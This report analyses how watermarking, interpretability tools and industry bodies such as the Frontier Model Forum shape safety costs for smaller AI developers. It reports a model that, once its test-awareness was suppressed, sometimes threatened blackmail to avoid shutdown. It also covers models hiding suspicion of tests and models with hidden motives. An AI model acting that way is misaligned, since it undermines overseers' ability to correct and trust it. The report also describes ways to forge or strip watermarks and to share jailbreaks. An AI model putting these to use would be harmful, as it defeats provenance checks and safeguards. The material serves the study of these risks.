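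A hypothetical challenger has $100 million in annual revenue and a $40 million annual computing bill. If watermarking raised that bill by 0.57%, it would cost $228,000 a year. If some customers left because they prefer unmarked text, and revenue fell by 2%, the company would lose $2 million. Most of the cost of watermarking may therefore be D, the decision rule's term for the cost of delay and lost features, which free code does not reduce.

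If every rival watermarks its text, customers who dislike watermarks have nowhere else to go, so a new competitor loses no customers by doing the same. But the last company without a watermark can attract everyone who wants to avoid detection, so it has the strongest reason to hold out.

### Secret keys and open detectors

SynthID's text detector uses the same key that creates the mark. Anyone who obtains the key can forge the mark on text that a company's model never wrote, or edit marked text until the detector no longer flags it. A company can't hand out the key with the detector, so it has to run the detector itself.

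Even then, an attacker can submit a marked image, change it slightly, and resubmit it until the detector stops finding the mark. According to Whitwam, in *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*, this risk is why Google did not offer the public an automated checking service in May 2026. Google's website now limits daily use and bars bulk checks by software.

Access to text detectors is narrower. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations one by one. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and educational organisations, and to some businesses that must check their own output, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. These restrictions protect the mark, but they also prevent ordinary readers from checking text for it.

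Separate keys weaken the network effect as well. Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from another company, even one that uses the same free code, so a teacher would have to ask each company in turn. A single service could try every key, but with ten keys and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, it would wrongly flag almost 10% of human passages. It could raise its cutoffs to prevent this, but would then miss more marked text.

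If all the companies used one key, a single test could detect all their watermarks. But a leak at any company would compromise them all, and each company could forge text that seemed to come from a rival. Leading companies would therefore have good reason to refuse the key to a newcomer they didn't trust. It would be safer for a trusted body to hold all the keys and run the checks, but somebody would have to pay for it.

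### Models that people can download

Watermarks, like safety classifiers, are less effective when a model's weights are open. SynthID's text watermark is added by the software that samples each token, which is separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads a model can run it with ordinary sampling software and get unmarked text. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on open models is difficult.

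The challenger can still watermark the output of its own website and paid service, but the leaders' free code can't ensure that output is watermarked when other people run copies of the model. A watermark trained into the weights would be harder to avoid, although further training might remove it.

### Labelling laws

Separate laws govern the marking of AI-generated content, so the general legal thresholds for frontier developers don't limit these duties. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires generative AI providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The duty began on August 2, 2026, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on December 2. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

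Marking AI-generated content has a voluntary code of practice, separate from the one for general-purpose models. Signing saves legal work because, as the European Commission explains, authorities in different countries may each assess the measures of a company that doesn't sign. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, around half of them small or young. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* names Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Cohere among the signatories. Meta also signed, although it did not sign the code for general-purpose models.

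California's rules also took effect in August 2026, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The state's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio from generators with more than a million monthly users. The companies behind these generators must give the public a free detection tool, which limits how far they can protect a watermark by restricting access to the detector.

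China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Providers must add visible labels to content that could mislead people and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Online platforms must check uploads for these labels. The rules encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them.

### Law or free code

For text, the evidence suggests that companies adopted watermarking mainly because of the law. Google described its method and made the code available in October 2024, but Anthropic didn't announce its version until August 2026, the month the EU duty began, and said it was acting to comply. OpenAI followed in October, and *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also presents the company's change as a response to the AI Act.

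OpenAI's rollout gives the clearest comparison, because the company has the same technology everywhere but marks eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the EU. Customers who build on its models have to switch the mark on themselves. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but partly because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region.

The evidence for voluntary adoption is stronger for images. OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata in 2024 and adopted SynthID three months before the EU duty began. It may have been preparing for the law, which the EU had already passed, but it also had reasons of its own to help people recognise fakes.

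Free code seems to have affected how companies comply more than whether they comply. Anthropic could adopt a published method that had already been through a large live test, and a challenger facing the same deadline can skip the same research. OpenAI built its own method, so free code doesn't guarantee a common standard.

The law doesn't yet guarantee readers a single place to check text for marks either. On the day the grace period ended, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that the EU was still drafting common standards for marks and for detectors that work together. Until those standards exist, companies can mark their text without providing such a place.

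## Shared interpretability tools

Legal deadlines pushed developers to watermark text, but there is no such deadline for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. None of the five practices expected of frontier developers includes it either. Free interpretability tools therefore reduce the cost of research more than the cost of compliance.

The tools find which patterns in a model's activations (the internal numbers that probes also use) correspond to concepts, and trace how those patterns lead to an output. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but researchers found a pattern for it partway through Claude's processing. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude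 answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern must have helped produce the answer.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model seems to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, so each number is involved in many concepts and means little alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that sorts this mixture into features, each of which ideally matches one concept.

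In an invented example, a model's activations have only three numbers, and an SAE has four features. When the model processes "baguette", its activation is (3.1, 1.9, 0.2).

1. The SAE scores each feature by how strongly the activation points in that feature's direction.
2. It sets every score below a threshold, here 0.5, to zero.
3. It multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds the results, which gives (3.1, 1.9, 0).
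4. During training, the software compares this rebuilt activation with the original and adjusts the SAE to reduce a penalty.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Score after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Food | (0, 1, 0) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Sport | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Weather | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −3.4 | 0 |

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the penalty that Google DeepMind used:

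Penalty = squared error + λ × number of features used

If λ (lambda) is 0.05, using "French" and "food" gives an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.10, for a total of 0.14. Adding "sport" would remove the error but raise the penalty to 0.15, so the SAE's total is lower without it. This keeps the list of features short enough for a person to read.

The features an SAE learns come without labels. To work out what a feature means, researchers look at the passages where it scores highest and describe what those passages have in common, or ask a language model to do it.

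SAEs rebuild activations only approximately. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from November 2026, tested SAEs from several developers. On one layer of a small Google model, an SAE that used about 38 features at a time left 23% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and one that used about 76 left 19%. Lieberum and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on a reliable way to measure an SAE's quality.

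### What the leaders released

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024. Its main release has more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which cover every layer of the open-weights models Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of a larger one. The SAEs contain over 30 million features, though many probably overlap. The licence allows commercial use.

Making Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of disk space. A fifth of GPT-3's training computation is roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, by the usual estimate. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, that much computing would take about 42,000 chip-hours and cost about $125,000, not including storage and salaries.

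Few university researchers could spend that on one experiment, but a company that trains general-purpose models could. A challenger probably saves more on engineering, because Lieberum and colleagues also published their training settings and explained how they handled the data. Training one SAE without delays could require reading more than a gibibyte from disk every second.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes tools for every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. The tools required about 110 petabytes of storage, five times as much as the original Gemma Scope. They also cover the versions of Gemma 3 tuned for chat, so researchers can study refusals and attempts to get round them.

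Anthropic released its circuit-tracing code in May 2025. The code uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, while a transcoder predicts the output of part of a layer from its input. The software connects transcoder features in different layers to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to an answer. A user can then change a feature and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. The Gemma graphs use transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, so Google DeepMind's release made Anthropic's more useful.

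Both releases are available on Neuronpedia, a free website that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created in 2023. Visitors can search for features, read their descriptions and adjust them to see how a model's answers change. Anthropic is one of its listed funders. In March 2025 Lin released the site's code and more than four terabytes of data (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). A challenger can run a private copy with its own model and data, without showing an unreleased model to anyone.

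### Paying again for each model

Each SAE fits one layer of one model, so Gemma Scope is no use for examining a Mistral model. A challenger can use free SAEs to study other companies' models but still has to train SAEs for its own, as a project at Alibaba shows. Deng, Wan and colleagues (*SASFT*, 2025) wanted to stop models from slipping into the wrong language, such as by putting Chinese words in an English answer. They used Gemma Scope for Google's models. For Meta's Llama 3.1, they used Llama Scope, a free set of 256 SAEs released partly to spare others from repeating the training (He, Shu and colleagues, *Llama Scope*, 2024). They trained new SAEs for Alibaba's own Qwen3 models.

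A challenger that adapts someone else's open model can avoid much of this cost. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the original version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on its chat version. A challenger that trains its models from scratch has to make new tools for each one.

In 2026, Alibaba released its own set of SAEs, with 14 groups covering seven Qwen models (Qwen Team, *Qwen-Scope*, 2026). It is the only set on Neuronpedia that a challenger made for its own models. Researchers at Fudan University made the SAEs for a small DeepSeek model, and the site lists no Mistral models.

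Outsiders have also filled gaps in Alibaba's release, which mostly covers models before chat training and relies on private data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in June 2026, adds SAEs trained on public text for the chat versions of Qwen3.

The software carries over to new models more easily than the SAEs do. Anthropic's circuit tracer at first worked only with selected models. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tracer now works with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers format, once the user writes a short file that identifies the model's parts. The user still needs transcoders for that model.

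Newer methods vary in how much computing power they need. Anthropic found the spider pattern with the Jacobian lens, which identifies, for each word, the activation pattern that makes a model more likely to say that word later. *JLence*, an outside project, reproduced the method for small Qwen and Gemma models on a single Mac, with a few hundred lines of code. Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences, need far more computing power. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), developers must further train two copies of the model and then generate hundreds of tokens about each activation they examine. Anthropic has released code for both methods.

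### How research tools could help with compliance

The most direct benefit for compliance so far is in training models to refuse harmful requests. The Qwen Team used SAEs to find safety-related features that its training examples rarely activated, then generated examples that activated them. The table compares two sets of 8,000 safety examples. Half of the second set came from this method.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
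|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 ordinary | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 ordinary and 4,000 feature-guided | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

The second set did nearly as well overall as 120,000 ordinary examples, which scored 78.75%. But the improvement came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests, and the model became slightly easier to misuse. The method therefore lowers the cost of lost features, because fewer customers have harmless requests refused, but the result does not show that a challenger can use it to make its model harder to misuse.

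Interpretability could also make safety tests more trustworthy. Reflection AI's check of Beam's written reasoning could not reveal whether Beam suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for this kind of suspicion in Claude. It found signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, where Claude never voiced any suspicion, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

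Such suspicion can change the result. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns linked to noticing a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. A challenger that only runs the free test could publish a good result without learning that it depended on the model's suspicion.

Better tools may also make audits cheaper. Anthropic trained a version of Claude with a hidden motive and measured how often an auditor could identify it. Without access to the training data that had created the motive, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. An auditor that fails at least 85% of the time can't certify that a model is safe, and the autoencoders' explanations sometimes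 include invented details. Anthropic nevertheless uses the method in its pre-release audits.

Free tools are also used to train people. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, mentions that ARENA, an AI safety course, uses Gemma Scope in its teaching material. People who learned on free tools could help relieve the expected shortage of auditors in Illinois, which would benefit challengers as well as leaders.

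If leading developers come to examine a model's activations routinely before release, regulators may later treat this as one of the "industry-consensus best practices" that large developers must take into account. Challengers with trained staff and working software would then spend less to comply. They would still have to pay for tools that fit their own models, and the leading developers' newest methods may be among the most expensive.

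### Spillover into capability

Engineers who understand why a model fails can often improve it, so safety research may also advance capability. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses how much of this research should be public given this possibility.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines an early example of interpretability research informing the design of a new model. Hungry Hungry Hippos is an alternative to the usual design for language models, and its designers drew on findings about how existing models copy patterns from earlier in a text. The essay argues that the new design is unlikely to become the best available or to speed up AI much, but that there is still a strong case against publishing most good interpretability research.

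Alibaba's work on language mixing shows more directly how research using a leader's free tools helped a challenger improve its product. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to find features that respond to only one language. Deng and colleagues then used that finding to build a training method that penalises a model when features for the wrong language score too high. The method cut unwanted switching by more than half in most of their tests. In one test of a small Qwen model, the share of answers that slipped into Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%.

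Leading AI developers benefit from interpretability tools in the same way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic find the training data responsible.

These improvements fix particular faults, and there is less evidence that the tools make models more capable in general. The Qwen Team used SAEs in training to sharply reduce endless repetition. Qwen3-8B's score on a multilingual mathematics test rose from 70.1% to 72.4%, but its score for following instructions fell from 71.0% to 69.0%. The team had first tried using features to generate better answers for training, but this wasn't enough to produce correct multi-step reasoning.

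Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made basic SAE research a lower priority when it released Gemma Scope 2. If SAEs have limited practical power, they pose less risk of spillover but are also less valuable for safety. Stronger methods would increase both the risk and the safety value.

Using interpretability tools in training creates a separate problem, because the model may learn to evade them. Goodfire, a start-up that develops such training methods, warns that simply penalising an SAE feature will eventually fail as the model finds another way to express the concept. This matters little if the feature tracks stray Chinese words, but if it tracks deception, the developer could lose its means of detecting deception. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, two of Goodfire's staff acknowledge that their methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier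 models yet.

Spillover so far looks real but modest. It supports sharing by giving challengers a commercial reason to learn tools that no norm requires, and they can later use those tools for safety. But better challenger models also narrow the leader's lead, which makes a race more dangerous.

One way to limit spillover is to share the most useful findings only among researchers who promise not to use them to advance capability. That would turn a public good into a club good, and the club might exclude the challengers that most need help with safety.

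## Who may join the industry bodies and what members get

Industry bodies circulate safety knowledge that is too sensitive to publish. Only members receive it, so the rules on joining determine which developers benefit. The main body for frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The news list in the forum's *Publications* shows no new member since then, and *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the forum's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, names the same six companies. The forum does not include xAI, Cohere, Mistral AI or any Chinese developer.

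The Frontier Model Forum is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Between 55% and 61% of its spending went on programmes, and most of the rest went on administration. This budget pays for meetings, reports and a secure channel between companies, but not for large-scale testing of members' models. Each member has one seat on the six-person board. US tax law treats the forum as a business association, and it has a policy against lobbying.

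### The admission rules

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets five conditions. An applicant must:

- provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale
- acknowledge in public that these models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks
- provide evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lives, and that a review can delay or suspend deployment
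- provide evidence that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society
- take part in the forum's workshops and activities, and help fund its safety work for at least three years

The annual report of December 2025 restates these conditions more briefly, with the same wording on capability.

Several of the forum's membership terms are loose. State laws define a frontier developer by the number of operations used in training, but the forum's rules contain no such figure and don't specify who judges the evidence. A member must have a review process that can stop a release, even if it has never stopped one. These loose terms let the forum admit an unusual applicant or turn away a competitor without pointing to a clear failure.

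Membership is also weak evidence that a company's safety framework is strict. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules on who decides. All of these companies except xAI are members of the forum or part of a group that is.

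### Three kinds of applicant

Money and scale would probably be the main obstacles for a small laboratory that releases open weights. If members supplied all of the forum's 2025 revenue in equal shares, each paid $500,000. At that rate, three years of membership would cost $1.5 million, more than seven times the $200,000 spent on developing the WMDP questions. The forum may well charge small companies less, but it publishes no scale of fees. The laboratory would also have to show that it can build frontier models or serve them to many users, and it may lack the computing power for either.

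The condition about reviews is hard to apply to open-weights models, because a laboratory can delay a release but can't suspend deployment once people have copied the model. Reflection AI would have a better chance of admission than most, since it has a risk framework and it paid outsiders to help test Beam and published the results. The forum would still have to decide whether a model that competes mainly with other open-weights models counts as "frontier".

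A large challenger with no published framework could easily pay the fees and prove its capability, but it would fail the condition on published guidelines. It could fix this fairly easily, because the rule requires only guidelines, which may be less than a full framework. Such frameworks were still new when Amazon and Meta joined. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul that same month to publish them. A company whose chief executive dismisses warnings about AI risk could find it harder to acknowledge that risk publicly.

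Applicants of this kind are becoming rare, mainly because of the law. A large frontier developer that operates in California must publish a framework whether or not it seeks membership. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI and others published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI could therefore formally meet the condition today, and it may be absent only because it hasn't applied.

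The written rules do not exclude Chinese developers such as Alibaba or DeepSeek by nationality. Companies outside the United States can produce the documents. METR lists frameworks from Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, though none of the three belongs to the forum. One obstacle for Chinese developers is American export controls, which restrict the technology that members may send to China. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on which security information companies can share under those controls. Another obstacle is that several members accuse Chinese developers of copying their models.

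Chinese companies do join other industry bodies. Ant Group joined the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a standards body for AI agents with 305 members, in October 2026. Open standards raise fewer secrecy problems, and American export rules generally exempt information that is already public. A Chinese developer can therefore legally receive a free classifier, though perhaps not a confidential warning.

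### What the forum gives everyone

By the end of July 2026, the forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Four of the technical reports cover the main parts of a safety framework: testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. The fifth covers cyber risks. The briefs are shorter and include guidance on when a model's biological knowledge calls for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

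A challenger writing its first framework can start from these documents, which should save weeks of staff time, but it still has to run the tests and pay for the safeguards. The documents describe what six large companies do, so a firm with 50 employees may have to work out for itself which steps it can simplify.

The forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund that pays for outside research. The forum's four founding members set it up in late 2023 with Schmidt Sciences, two other philanthropic foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute (not Meridian Labs, which looks after Petri) ran the fund at first. The forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

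The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The grants averaged roughly $330,000 in the first round and $470,000 in the second, enough for a small team to build a test. One grant supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and another paid for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. At the end of 2025, the developers were withholding the prompts until reviewers had judged whether publishing them would be dangerous.

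The forum can lower costs for companies outside it. Reflection AI is not a member, but it used the virology test on Beam and so avoided writing hundreds of expert questions. The fund pays researchers, so a challenger benefits only if a grant produces something it can use. Most of the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent research problems, which may or may not match what a newcomer needs.

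### What only members get

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which its *FMF Information Sharing* page defines. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws in models or their safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, along with details about the attackers. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human control. The agreement is voluntary and separate from membership, but all six members have signed it.

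An invented example shows how it might save money:

1. A tester at one company finds a way of phrasing requests that makes its model explain how to break into a network.
2. The company sends the prompts to the other members through the forum's confidential channel.
3. The others try the prompts on their own models, since the same trick often works on several.
4. Any company whose model fails adjusts its filter or retrains the model before attackers discover the trick.

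Suppose each of the six finds 40 such flaws a year, and a quarter of them also affect any given rival. Each member then receives 50 useful warnings a year from the other five. An outsider has to find those flaws itself or wait until somebody uses them publicly.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared material in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. The forum credits the sharing with helping members make their systems safer, but doesn't say how many warnings were shared or give an example of a flaw that someone fixed. The channel clearly works, but how much it saves is unknown.

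Some of this material would be dangerous to publish, since a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers as much as defenders. The forum has proposed three levels of disclosure for biological test results, with some made public, some shared only with trusted experts and some kept within the company. A members-only body is better suited than a public website to sharing the results meant for trusted experts.

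Membership does not change a company's duty to report incidents to the state, so members still need their own staff for that work. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a government workshop, the forum distinguishes its continuous exchange of knowledge from formal notices to an authority and states that it plays no part in mandatory reporting.

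### Paying before joining

In the decision rule, published reports and grants can reduce F, the fixed cost, for any developer. Membership adds to B, the benefit of complying, but only for companies that already comply.

Suppose membership is worth another $10 million, after fees, to the earlier challenger with a benefit of $30 million. The prospect of joining then raises its benefit to $40 million. If free tools have already cut its fixed cost, so that compliance costs $39 million, it complies. If it has to pay the whole fixed cost itself, compliance costs $45 million, as in the earlier case, and $40 million isn't enough. Membership can therefore bring in a challenger whose shortfall is smaller than the value of membership. A challenger deterred by the fixed cost needs help earlier, before it has passed the entry test.

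Shared test data and procedures could lower members' compliance costs for their next model. A challenger that expects to release many models should count those later savings, though a young company with one model and little cash probably can't.

Members have their own reasons to keep the test. Each new member could leak a jailbreak, and a company with a poor safety record may be more likely to do so. A weak challenger also contributes less. In the example above, a seventh member that found only four flaws a year would give each of the others one useful warning and receive 60 in return. The members have little reason to admit it if they care only about exchanging warnings, but it may be the most valuable recruit if they want the norm to spread.

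Staged membership could meet both concerns. Applicants might promise to publish a framework within a year and receive test data and draft procedures immediately, but get the jailbreak collections only after keeping that promise. The forum has announced a smaller step, a trial of information sharing with non-member companies. It plans to start with "other frontier AI companies", which would help xAI sooner than a small laboratory. In his June testimony, Meserole still described the agreement as one among members.

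### The distillation dispute

Members have also used the forum against some of their competitors. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the method is ordinary and often legitimate. Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics use distillation in research. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic object when a rival uses it to build a competing product, which they consider a breach of their terms of service.

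Anthropic published the most detailed accusation in February 2026, reporting that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation attempts. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy ordinary customer could easily reach. To catch such a campaign, a company has to notice that the accounts are connected, which is easier if companies compare what they have seen.

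By April, the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect these attempts, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The forum had published a brief on the subject on February 23, the same day as Anthropic's accusation.

Meserole defends this work on safety grounds. Distillation passes on the teacher model's abilities but not its safeguards, and if the developer then releases the student model's weights, anyone can use those abilities without a filter. The argument is sound within its limits, because a safety norm should prevent developers from cheaply obtaining dangerous capabilities without the tests and refusals that came with them.

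But the companies would want to stop distillation even if every student model were safe, because it helps competitors catch up. Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation but doubts that it is the main reason they keep pace. She supports sharing threat intelligence but warns that tighter controls may also block legitimate customers. A new competitor that runs Petri on a leading company's model could be one of them, because an automated monitor could mistake its traffic for distillation.

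The effect on the forum's standing depends on the challenger. Chinese developers now have good reason to see the forum as an alliance against them, and are less likely to trust its advice or tell it about their own flaws. A Western company that sells access to a closed model might welcome the protection, since rivals could distil its model too. An open-weights developer gains nothing from the protection, because anyone can download its model. All of them would reasonably want to know whether information they share for safety reasons could later help a member compete with them.

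### What competition law allows

Competition law limits these arrangements because it forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar ban. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal whatever the motive, but they usually judge an exchange of technical information by its purpose and its likely effect on competition. The table applies these principles to safety information.

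| What rivals share | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak and a way to block it | Low risk, since it reveals little about anyone's commercial plans |
| Dangerous-capability results for an unreleased model | Some risk, since they hint at what a rival is about to sell |
| Details of accounts suspected of distillation | Unclear; companies may fight abuse together, but a joint decision to cut off a competitor could count as a boycott |
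| Release dates, or an agreement to delay | High risk, since customers lose the competition to release sooner |
| Prices, including any charge for safety features | Illegal if the companies agree on them |

The March 2025 agreement covers material in the first three rows. The forum reports that its legal and technical arrangements protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within antitrust law. Its members are evidently still unsure about some of the legal limits, since Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may exchange and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Until regulators provide it, careful lawyers will probably tell companies to share less than the law permits.

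The law is most lenient toward cooperation that reduces F and strictest toward cooperation that reduces D, the cost of delay. Six companies can share a test that saves two months of work, but they risk breaking the law if they all agree to wait two months before releasing a model. A government could require the delay or exempt such an agreement, but a private industry body can't exempt itself.

Competition law can also protect outsiders. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court struck down rules that let a news agency's member newspapers keep their competitors from joining. The forum's entry test is easier to defend because it concerns capability and safety, and developers can compete without being members. If customers or regulators treated membership as proof of safety, a rejected developer would have a stronger legal case.

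### The planned Standards Authority

Three of the forum's founders, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, now want a body with more power over developers' conduct. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for joint testing and auditing on September 12. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later.

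The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. By law, most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm it expels can hardly stay in business. A government agency supervises FINRA. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the companies were going ahead without federal oversight.

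Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. At the time of the report, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not chosen a chief executive or announced any enforcement powers or rules on who may join.

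Without legal backing, the authority could do little to a developer that ignored it. Its standards might still matter if customers wrote them into contracts or a state accepted its certificates. Once Illinois begins to require audits, a list of certified auditors would spare a new developer the search for a competent one. The list would also give that developer's largest competitors influence over who may audit it.

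A single testing standard could save money too, since a newcomer now has to compare several leaders' frameworks to work out what people expect of it. The saving depends on who writes the standard. Rules that suit companies with closed models and large safety teams could make compliance more expensive for everyone else, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, made a similar complaint in September when he accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and who could take part. Cohere competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the outcome. But it has also published its own safety framework, and it is the kind of challenger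 that an effort to spread the norm would want to include.

Fees could matter as much as standards. Hassabis wrote that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire experts and pay for computing. If it spent $100 million a year and ten members split the bill equally, each would pay $10 million, which is a fifth of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million. Fees proportional to revenue would avoid this problem, but the largest members might then expect the most votes.

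The Trump administration has since backed self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Two companies outside the forum, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House accord, so they have at least made public promises about safety. But all six signatories are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), and none is a small challenger.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

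The Open Secure AI Alliance, a newer project of the non-profit Linux Foundation, has taken almost the opposite approach to membership. It began on July 27, 2026 with roughly two dozen members. A week later it had more than 120, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Open Secure AI Alliance |
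|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Running since 2023 | Planned | Running since July 2026 |
| Members | Six AI developers | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | More than 120 organisations by August 2026 |
| Who may join | Frontier developers with a safety record | Not announced | Companies, researchers and governments |
| What it offers | Public reports; confidential warnings for members | Testing standards and certified auditors | Free security tools; a proposed exchange of incident reports |

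The Open Secure AI Alliance invites anyone who wants to help build shared defences, and its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, mentions no test of capability or past conduct. A small open-weights laboratory could therefore join on its first day. Members can contribute tools or research, work on standards and help shape advice to policymakers.

Members are contributing working code. Microsoft has added PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Amazon has added a language for writing rules on what software may access. Both companies also belong to the forum, so a company can be a member of both bodies. Palo Alto Networks and Okta have contributed tools for AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by early August.

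These tools mostly secure agents that are already in use. They help a bank control which files an agent can open, but they don't test whether a new model could help make a weapon. The members named so far include many deployers and security vendors, such as Visa, Capital One and CrowdStrike. A long membership list is therefore weak evidence that challengers are adopting the norms for frontier models. The alliance also has commercial interests. Nvidia, one of its most active members, sells more chips when more companies build and run their own models.

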